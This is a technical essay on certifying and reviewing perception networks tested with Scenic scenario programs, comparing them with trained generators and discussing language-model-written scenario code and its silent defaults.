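For the airplane made of splats, the classifier is certainly right on 74.5% of the intervals and makes at least one error on 4%. The remaining 21.5% are unresolved. Each interval is about 0.006° wide, so a camera 40 metres away moves only about 4 millimetres within it.

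This is an advance on MetaRoom because the small intervals together cover the whole circle. But the classifier's task is simple, and results on harder tasks were mixed. For an object detector based on YOLO2, Ji and colleagues certified between 42% and 80% of the intervals, depending on the scene. The detector only had to report a box above a given confidence, so a confident box in the wrong place would apparently pass. For a network that estimates an object's position to within 20%, they certified between 22% and 70% of the intervals.

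One limitation is that the method bounds each pixel separately, so the network also has to be right on combinations of pixel colours that no camera position produces.

### How much of a program's support a proof can cover

The certification experiments vary only the camera. The six-line program for an oncoming car, for example, also varies that car's position and angle, the models and colours of both cars, the time of day and the weather. Li and colleagues computed bounds on the images when trees moved by up to 1 metre or changed colour or opacity, and Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of whole NeRF scenes, but neither team reports certifying a network over such changes.

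Simple splitting would also take far too long to cover several parameters at once. The airplane experiment took 19 hours for one parameter. Adding a second parameter split into 100 parts would increase that to 79 days, and adding three such parameters would increase it to more than 2,000 years. Better bounds could reduce the number of parts, but a program with a dozen continuous parameters is far beyond the present method.

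Some semantic parameters don't correspond to a simple range in a splat scene. A different car model needs a different set of blobs, and the scene keeps the lighting of the original photographs. An engineer could reconstruct the scene several times and verify each version, but this would not cover the conditions between those versions.

Moving systems add another difficulty because bounds on the image lead to bounds on the steering, which lead to bounds on the next position, and so on. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* explains that passing a set of states through an image layer adds further error to the bounds. Li et al. and Ji et al. certify single images and leave control to future work.

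A proof over splats also assumes that the reconstruction is accurate. Ji and colleagues report a structural similarity to the photographs of 0.95 for the airplane but only 0.37 for a real garden. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but for the garden it covers images that differ greatly from what a camera would see.

For now, a proof can cover part of a program's support and tests can cover the rest. Suppose an engineer certifies a network on 75% of a program's scenes and then runs 3,000 clean tests on the other 25%. By the weak merge rule, the network succeeds on at least 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9977 = 99.94% of scenes, compared with 99.77% from the same number of tests alone. The tests must use the same splat scene as the proof, because another renderer would produce different images.

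A series of tests with no failures is less likely on the uncertified scenes, since they include all the failures. In the airplane experiment, about one in six of the uncertified intervals contained an error. Vin and colleagues plan to extend ScenicProver to accept neural network analysis as evidence.

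## What a reviewer can check in a program and in a generator

A statement such as "the system succeeds on at least 99.77% of the program's scenes" is useful only to someone who knows what those scenes are, often a reviewer who did not write the program, such as a safety assessor or an engineer at a company that buys the system. Fremont and colleagues' 2020 paper on Scenic contrasts scenario programs with GANs, which need a training set or a pretrained model and do not easily take declarative constraints (rules such as "no two cars overlap"). Scenic generates data in an "explainable, programmatic fashion" and requires only a simulator.

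How far this is true depends on what a reviewer can find out. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Which scenes are included?
2. How likely is each?
3. What is excluded?
4. Does a given real scene belong?
5. Is the label on each image right?
6. What changed since the last version?

### Answers for a program and for a generator

The table summarizes what a reviewer can check in a Scenic program of about 20 lines and in a trained generator whose inputs have no fixed meaning, such as an ordinary GAN.

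| Question | Scenario program | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes included | Read the ranges, the requirements and the library's defaults | Look at sampled images |
| Probabilities | Read them, then sample scenes to see the effect of the requirements | Label sampled images and count |
| Exclusions | Anything outside the ranges or missing from the library | Sampling cannot settle this |
| A given real scene | Yes or no, if the scene has a label | Distance to the closest image the generator can draw |
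| Labels | Right if the renderer draws what the scene contains | Right if the generator follows its input |
| Changes | Compare the text and the versions of the library and simulator | Run both versions and compare the images |

A program's requirements change the probabilities written in its text. A reviewer can see the final distribution by drawing 10,000 scenes, without rendering any, and plotting the distances, headings and weather. This is easy because each sampled scene is a list of named values. A generator's samples are pictures, so somebody has to label them before counting how many show rain.

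Exclusions matter most for a system with a written operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Fremont and colleagues suggest writing a very general program for this domain and using it to search for failures of the system. A reviewer can then compare the program with the written domain. If the domain of a taxiing system included light rain, for instance, a careful reviewer would notice that the TaxiNet program skips all rain below 25%. With a generator, the reviewer can only sample images. If 1,000 images contain no snow, the generator might still produce snow in up to 0.3% of its images (at 95% confidence), or it might never produce snow, since some GANs leave out whole kinds of image.

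For the fourth question, the two approaches have complementary weaknesses. Kim and colleagues treat a scene and its label as the same thing, so their search algorithm can give a yes or no for any labelled scene, but the answer does not depend on what the scene looks like. For a generator, software searches for the input that produces the image closest to a given photograph. This needs no labels and takes appearance into account, but someone has to decide how close is close enough, and a small distance can hide a serious omission. A distant pedestrian measuring 10 by 20 pixels makes up 0.03% of a 1000 by 600 pixel image, so a generated image without the pedestrian may count as a very good match.

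Programs have their clearest advantage over generators when a reviewer needs to see what changed between two versions. If an engineer widens a range from 20–40 metres to 10–40 metres, the reviewer can compare the two files and see that only one number has changed. Retraining a generator changes nearly all its weights, and the same input vector may then produce a different image. The reviewer can still compare the two versions statistically, for example by how well each reproduces a fixed set of photographs, but cannot tell what changed by reading the weights.

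### Code outside the twenty lines

These answers assume that the reviewer reads more than the program. The following example, adapted to current syntax, comes from the appendix to the 2020 paper:

```
param time = Range(8, 20) * 60
ego = new Car with visibleDistance 60
c2 = new Car visible
platoon = createPlatoonAt(c2, 5, dist=Range(2, 8))
```

A reviewer can see from the program's four lines that the time is between 8 am and 8 pm and that five cars form a line with gaps of 2 to 8 metres. The other details are set inside `createPlatoonAt`, a function in the GTA V library. As printed in the appendix, the function gives every car the same model as the first unless the program specifies otherwise. It also shifts each following car sideways by up to half a metre and points it exactly along the road. Every scene therefore contains five identical cars, which would happen in only one scene out of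 28,561 if Scenic picked each car independently from the library's 13 models. A detector that has trouble with lines of mixed vehicles could pass this test, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the four lines alone.

ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, includes a tool that turns a short list of attributes into a Scenic program. In the example on the *Scenarios* page of its documentation, one car has the strategy "aggressive" and another "conservative". A reviewer has to read the tool's code or the program it produces to learn how an aggressive car drives, even though the word seems to need no explanation.

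Reviewers can inspect such dependencies, though doing so takes time. Anyone can open the Scenic library and find the line that copies the car model. Maps are harder to check because a city's road network is too large to read line by line, and an error in it can put cars on the pavement without any change to the program.

The renderer is the largest dependency, and a reviewer can't inspect the one in GTA V, a closed commercial game. The game also added pedestrians on its own, which made some labels incomplete, so a conventional renderer doesn't guarantee the answer to the fifth question either. Scenic does require "only a simulator", but the simulator contains far more code than the program and determines every pixel.

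Few reviewers have time to read a rendering engine, even in an open-source simulator such as CARLA, so testing it is more practical. An engineer can store 100 scenes with their images and render them again after each update. If the renderer is deterministic and the images differ, something outside the program has changed. The reviewer can then compare the pairs of images instead of reading the code.

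### Readable numbers can be wrong

A reviewer can read a distribution in a program but needs traffic data to judge whether it is realistic. `Range(20, 40)` makes a gap of 21 metres as likely as one of 39, but real gaps are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Numbers taken from data can also go out of date. For car colours, Fremont and colleagues cite a 2012 DuPont report on colour popularity. A program that uses the library's default colours can look reasonable but generate too few cars in colours that have become common since then.

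One advantage of a generator is that it can learn roughly how often rain or lorries occur from a representative sample of road photographs, without anyone choosing a number. It can also learn combinations, such as which vehicles tend to drive at night, that a programmer would have to think of one by one. Its errors then come from the sample or the training, and developers can measure some of them by comparing its output with photographs they kept out of the training.

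The two approaches can be combined. Fremont and colleagues point out that a program can contain a distribution learned from data, for example for the distance between two cars. The reviewer then sees one fitted curve with a name and a unit, and can compare it with the recorded distances. This works well for a single quantity, but less well for a joint distribution over a dozen quantities, which would probably need a learned model as hard to read as a generator.

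### An auditor who works with a generator's inputs

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes AuditAI, a framework meant to let a reviewer test named properties even though the images come from a trained generator. A developer trains a classifier, and an auditor lists the properties it must have. Each property is a "unit test" for one kind of variation. For example, a classifier that detects glasses should give the same result when the face turns.

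The tests use the generator's latent space, which is the set of vectors z from which it draws images. Suppose that one entry of the vector, zᵢ, controls the angle of the face. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The developer trains an encoder e, which turns an image x into a vector z = e(x). The generator redraws the image from z, and the last layers of the classifier compute their answer from the same z.
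2. The auditor chooses an entry zᵢ and a radius ε.
3. For each test image, software replaces zᵢ with the interval from zᵢ − ε to zᵢ + ε and calculates how far the score of each class can vary as a result.
4. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the classifier gives the right answer throughout the interval.
5. A specification sheet lists the tested ranges along with the share of images for which step 4 failed.
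6. Before relying on the classifier for a new image, a user encodes the image and checks whether its zᵢ lies in the range on the sheet.

Steps 3 and 4 bypass the generated image. Bounds on all the pixels would be much wider than necessary, so the method carries the interval only through the layers that follow z. The developer also trains the networks to make the proofs succeed, by minimizing

L_task + γL_spec + δL_gen.

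The first term measures errors on ordinary images, the second measures errors in the worst case the bounds allow, and the third measures the generator's errors. The weights γ and δ set how much the last two terms count.

The table shows the share of test images for which the proof failed, in three of the tests.

| Classifier and variation | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
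| Pneumonia in chest X-rays, variation within the class | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |
| Glasses on faces, pose | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Vegetation on towers, brightness | 1% | 18% | 35% | 49% |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of real and generated X-rays to find out how large ε can be before the images stop looking real. Up to ε = 1.0, the workers picked out the real one about half the time, no better than guessing. From ε = 4.0, they were right more than 70% of the time, so the researchers say the sheet should leave out such ranges. This is a sensible safeguard that most work on generators lacks, although a radiologist might notice errors that crowd workers miss. An existing pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, agreed with the intended label on 85% of generated images at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2.0. In the remaining cases, either the classifier or the generated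 image was wrong, and the test does not show which.

The scheme requires the developer to build the classifier around the shared encoder, so an auditor cannot apply the method to a finished product from another company. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that a thorough audit requires a clear separation between development and testing, which they relax to make the proofs work.

Someone also has to establish what zᵢ means. For faces, the researchers used existing techniques to find the parts of z that control pose and expression. If the pose entry also changed the expression a little, the test would cover a mixture of both. The ranges in the motivating examples are in degrees, but the results are in units of ε, so an auditor would have to measure the generated faces to convert between them.

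The range check in step 6 is weaker than the proofs behind it. Each proof covers changes to zᵢ in one image, with the other entries fixed at that image's values. Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest combining the intervals of all training images into a single range for the sheet, for instance by extending the average interval by one standard deviation on each side. If zᵢ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over these images, and ε is 0.5, the listed range is −1.5 to 1.5. A new image with zᵢ = 0.3 passes the check even if its other entries are unlike those of any image in the proofs. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for the new image would show whether the classifier's answer is stable there, but not whether it is right, because nobody has labelled the image yet.

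The check also depends on the encoder. If the encoder assigns a face turned by 40° the value that stands for 10°, the image passes although it lies outside the tested range. Like the rendering gap for a scenario program, this error matters because the proof is about z, while the camera delivers x. The method seems to cope with some change in the data. After training on X-rays from one collection, the pneumonia classifier was right on 84% of 5,000 images from another, compared with 80% for a classifier trained to withstand small pixel changes. But in a test with altered brightness, 96 of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified were still vulnerable to pixel attacks.

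AuditAI gives an auditor a short list of properties with a number for each, which a plain GAN does not. A Scenic program already contains such a list, with units, but it provides no proof about the network.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can now write a scenario program from an English description. This takes little effort, but the reviewer may then be the first person to read the program closely.

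*Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns crash reports into Scenic programs. California requires companies to report every crash of a self-driving vehicle, and the researchers collected more than 500 of these reports. The system, which later papers call ScenicNL, prompts a language model to play three crash experts who agree on the relevant objects. The model then lists what the report leaves out, fills each gap with a value or a probability distribution, and writes the program in parts. Scenic's compiler checks each part, and the model corrects any errors the compiler finds.

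The system produced valid syntax 90% of the time, compared with between 0% and 26% for simpler ways of prompting. A program with valid syntax can still be wrong. Elmaaroufi and colleagues note that Scenic's compiler does not check types or references, and no compiler can detect that a cyclist is on the wrong side of the car. People with Scenic expertise therefore rated how accurately the programs matched the reports, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. The ratings cover only the easy reports, which have one moving road user.

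The details that the model fills in are the hardest part to review. In one example, a cyclist hits a stationary self-driving car. The model lists the cyclist's behaviour before the collision among the missing details, yet its program contains the line `BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)`. A reviewer can't tell from this line that neither number was in the collision report. If the unit is metres per second, as is usual in Scenic, the cyclist travels at 29 to 43 km/h in 95% of scenes. The standard deviation was supposed to express how uncertain the model was, but a slower speed of 18 km/h is five standard deviations below the mean, so the cyclist travels at that speed or less in only about one in 3.5 million scenes.

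Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) give the language model a smaller role in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*. GPT-4o mini reads the text and sketch in a US crash report and fills in a form with fields such as weather, road type and each vehicle's behaviour. A fixed template then turns the form into Scenic. Across 50 cases, 99% of the entries matched those in a form that people had filled in by hand. But the form, as printed, has no field for a vehicle's speed. The template defaults to 10 metres per second and varies the speed between 8 and 12. If the other vehicle's direction is missing from the report, the template makes it an oncoming vehicle, because that is the riskiest arrangement. The 99% therefore measures how well the model read the report, and does not cover the numbers that determine how the simulated crash unfolds.

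Two assessors also compared simulations with the original reports. For each scenario, Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variations and selected 20 they considered representative. On two of the road layouts, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match. Even if all 20 had been chosen at random and had no errors, up to 14% of the variations could be wrong, at 95% confidence.

The most detailed error figures come from Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*. They gave several language models 123 descriptions of traffic situations and counted how many of the resulting programs ran in CARLA. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 94 programs that ran. A person then compared each simulation with its description, one aspect at a time.

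| Aspect | Average match, programs that ran |
|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | 96% |
| Road layout | 91% |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | 83% |
| Traffic lights and signs | 75% |
| Dynamic objects, such as other cars and pedestrians | 58% |

The score is lowest for other road users, which usually matter most in a safety test. Their average falls to 44% if programs that did not run count as zero. The high score for weather may partly reflect easy cases. When a description does not clearly specify the weather, the map or the car, the system silently defaults to clear weather at noon, a particular CARLA town and a Lincoln. A reviewer who reads "clear noon" in the program can't tell whether the person who wrote the description wanted it.

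Models newer than Gemini 3 Flash are available and probably get more of the code right. The figures also depend heavily on the task. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write Scenic, the developers of an earlier system called ChatScene reported that 89% of its programs ran. Gao and colleagues measured 30% for the same system on their own descriptions. But even a better model cannot recover information that the description leaves out, such as a speed.

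### The programs in ScenicRules

ScenicRules contains both template-written and model-written programs. For ordinary traffic, a template produces the program from a list of manoeuvres and positions. Chang and colleagues wrote each possible situation as a short vector, so that a reviewer can calculate how well a selection covers the whole. Two other cars and a pedestrian give 3,232 possible situations, each with a seven-element vector. The researchers selected 100 so that every other situation differs from a selected one in at most two elements. It would be hard to describe a GAN's coverage this precisely. However, two situations that differ in only two elements could still be as different as a right turn with a car behind and a left turn with a car in a conflicting lane.

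Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for near-accidents from California crash reports, taking about 30 seconds for each. Chang and colleagues say that the programs typically needed only minor corrections by hand. They add that small errors persist, especially in complicated positions and behaviours, but do not quantify these errors. The documentation also warns that generated code may need manual review. All 27 example reports come from the group that Elmaaroufi and colleagues classed as hard and did not include in their ratings.

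ScenicRules makes the review easier by putting a description of the crash in a comment at the top of each program. There are 27 programs, few enough for one person to compare every description with the code below it. The description is a one-paragraph summary of the crash report, so a reviewer would miss an error in it without also opening the report. Marking each number in the program as reported, default or guessed would also help, because a reviewer could then ignore the reported numbers and concentrate on the defaults and guesses.

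A reviewer also needs to know which version of the benchmark a result comes from. The paper reports tests of 200 programs for ordinary traffic, while the documentation lists 300, including a third set with three other cars, so a failure rate for "the ScenicRules scenarios" could refer to either collection.

### Comparing a program with a regulation

A reviewer can check some programs against an official text. Of Gao and colleagues' 123 descriptions, 52 come from three United Nations vehicle regulations, on emergency braking (R152), automated lane keeping (R157) and driver assistance (R171). In one description from R171, the car ahead suddenly changes lanes to avoid a stationary motorcycle or heavy truck in the middle of the lane. A reviewer can check whether the program includes the car ahead, its lane change and both kinds of obstacle. A program that generates only trucks as the obstacle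 would fail this check, even if it ran without errors.

The description, as Gao and colleagues print it, contains no speeds or distances, so the programmer has to choose them or find them elsewhere in the regulation. This choice matters because nearly any system would pass at low speed. A match with the description shows that the program covers the right situation, but not that the simulation is accurate.

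### How well people read scenario programs

All of this assumes that a reviewer who reads a program understands it. Fremont and colleagues, in their study at GoMentum, describe Scenic as concise and readable, but they base this on the language's design, not on a test with readers. A reviewer could misread a program, since leaving out `relative to roadDirection` turns an angle to the road into a compass heading, and even Scenic's designers misjudged what its rules for soft requirements guarantee.

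Several studies asked people to judge generated programs or the resulting simulations. *David vs. Goliath* compared automatic quality scores with the judgements of 11 experts to find out which scores agreed with them. This helps in choosing a score, but it does not measure whether a reviewer can predict from a program's text what it will generate. Safa and colleagues' results suggest that people can disagree even about a finished simulation, since their two assessors counted different numbers of traffic violations in two of the six scenarios.

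Researchers could easily test this directly by giving reviewers a description and a program with planted errors, such as a missing requirement, a wrong unit or an unsuitable default in the library, and counting how many they find. A second group could receive 50 images rendered from the same program instead of the code. This group would probably notice cars that face the wrong way, but would be less likely than the first to notice that a rare case is missing.
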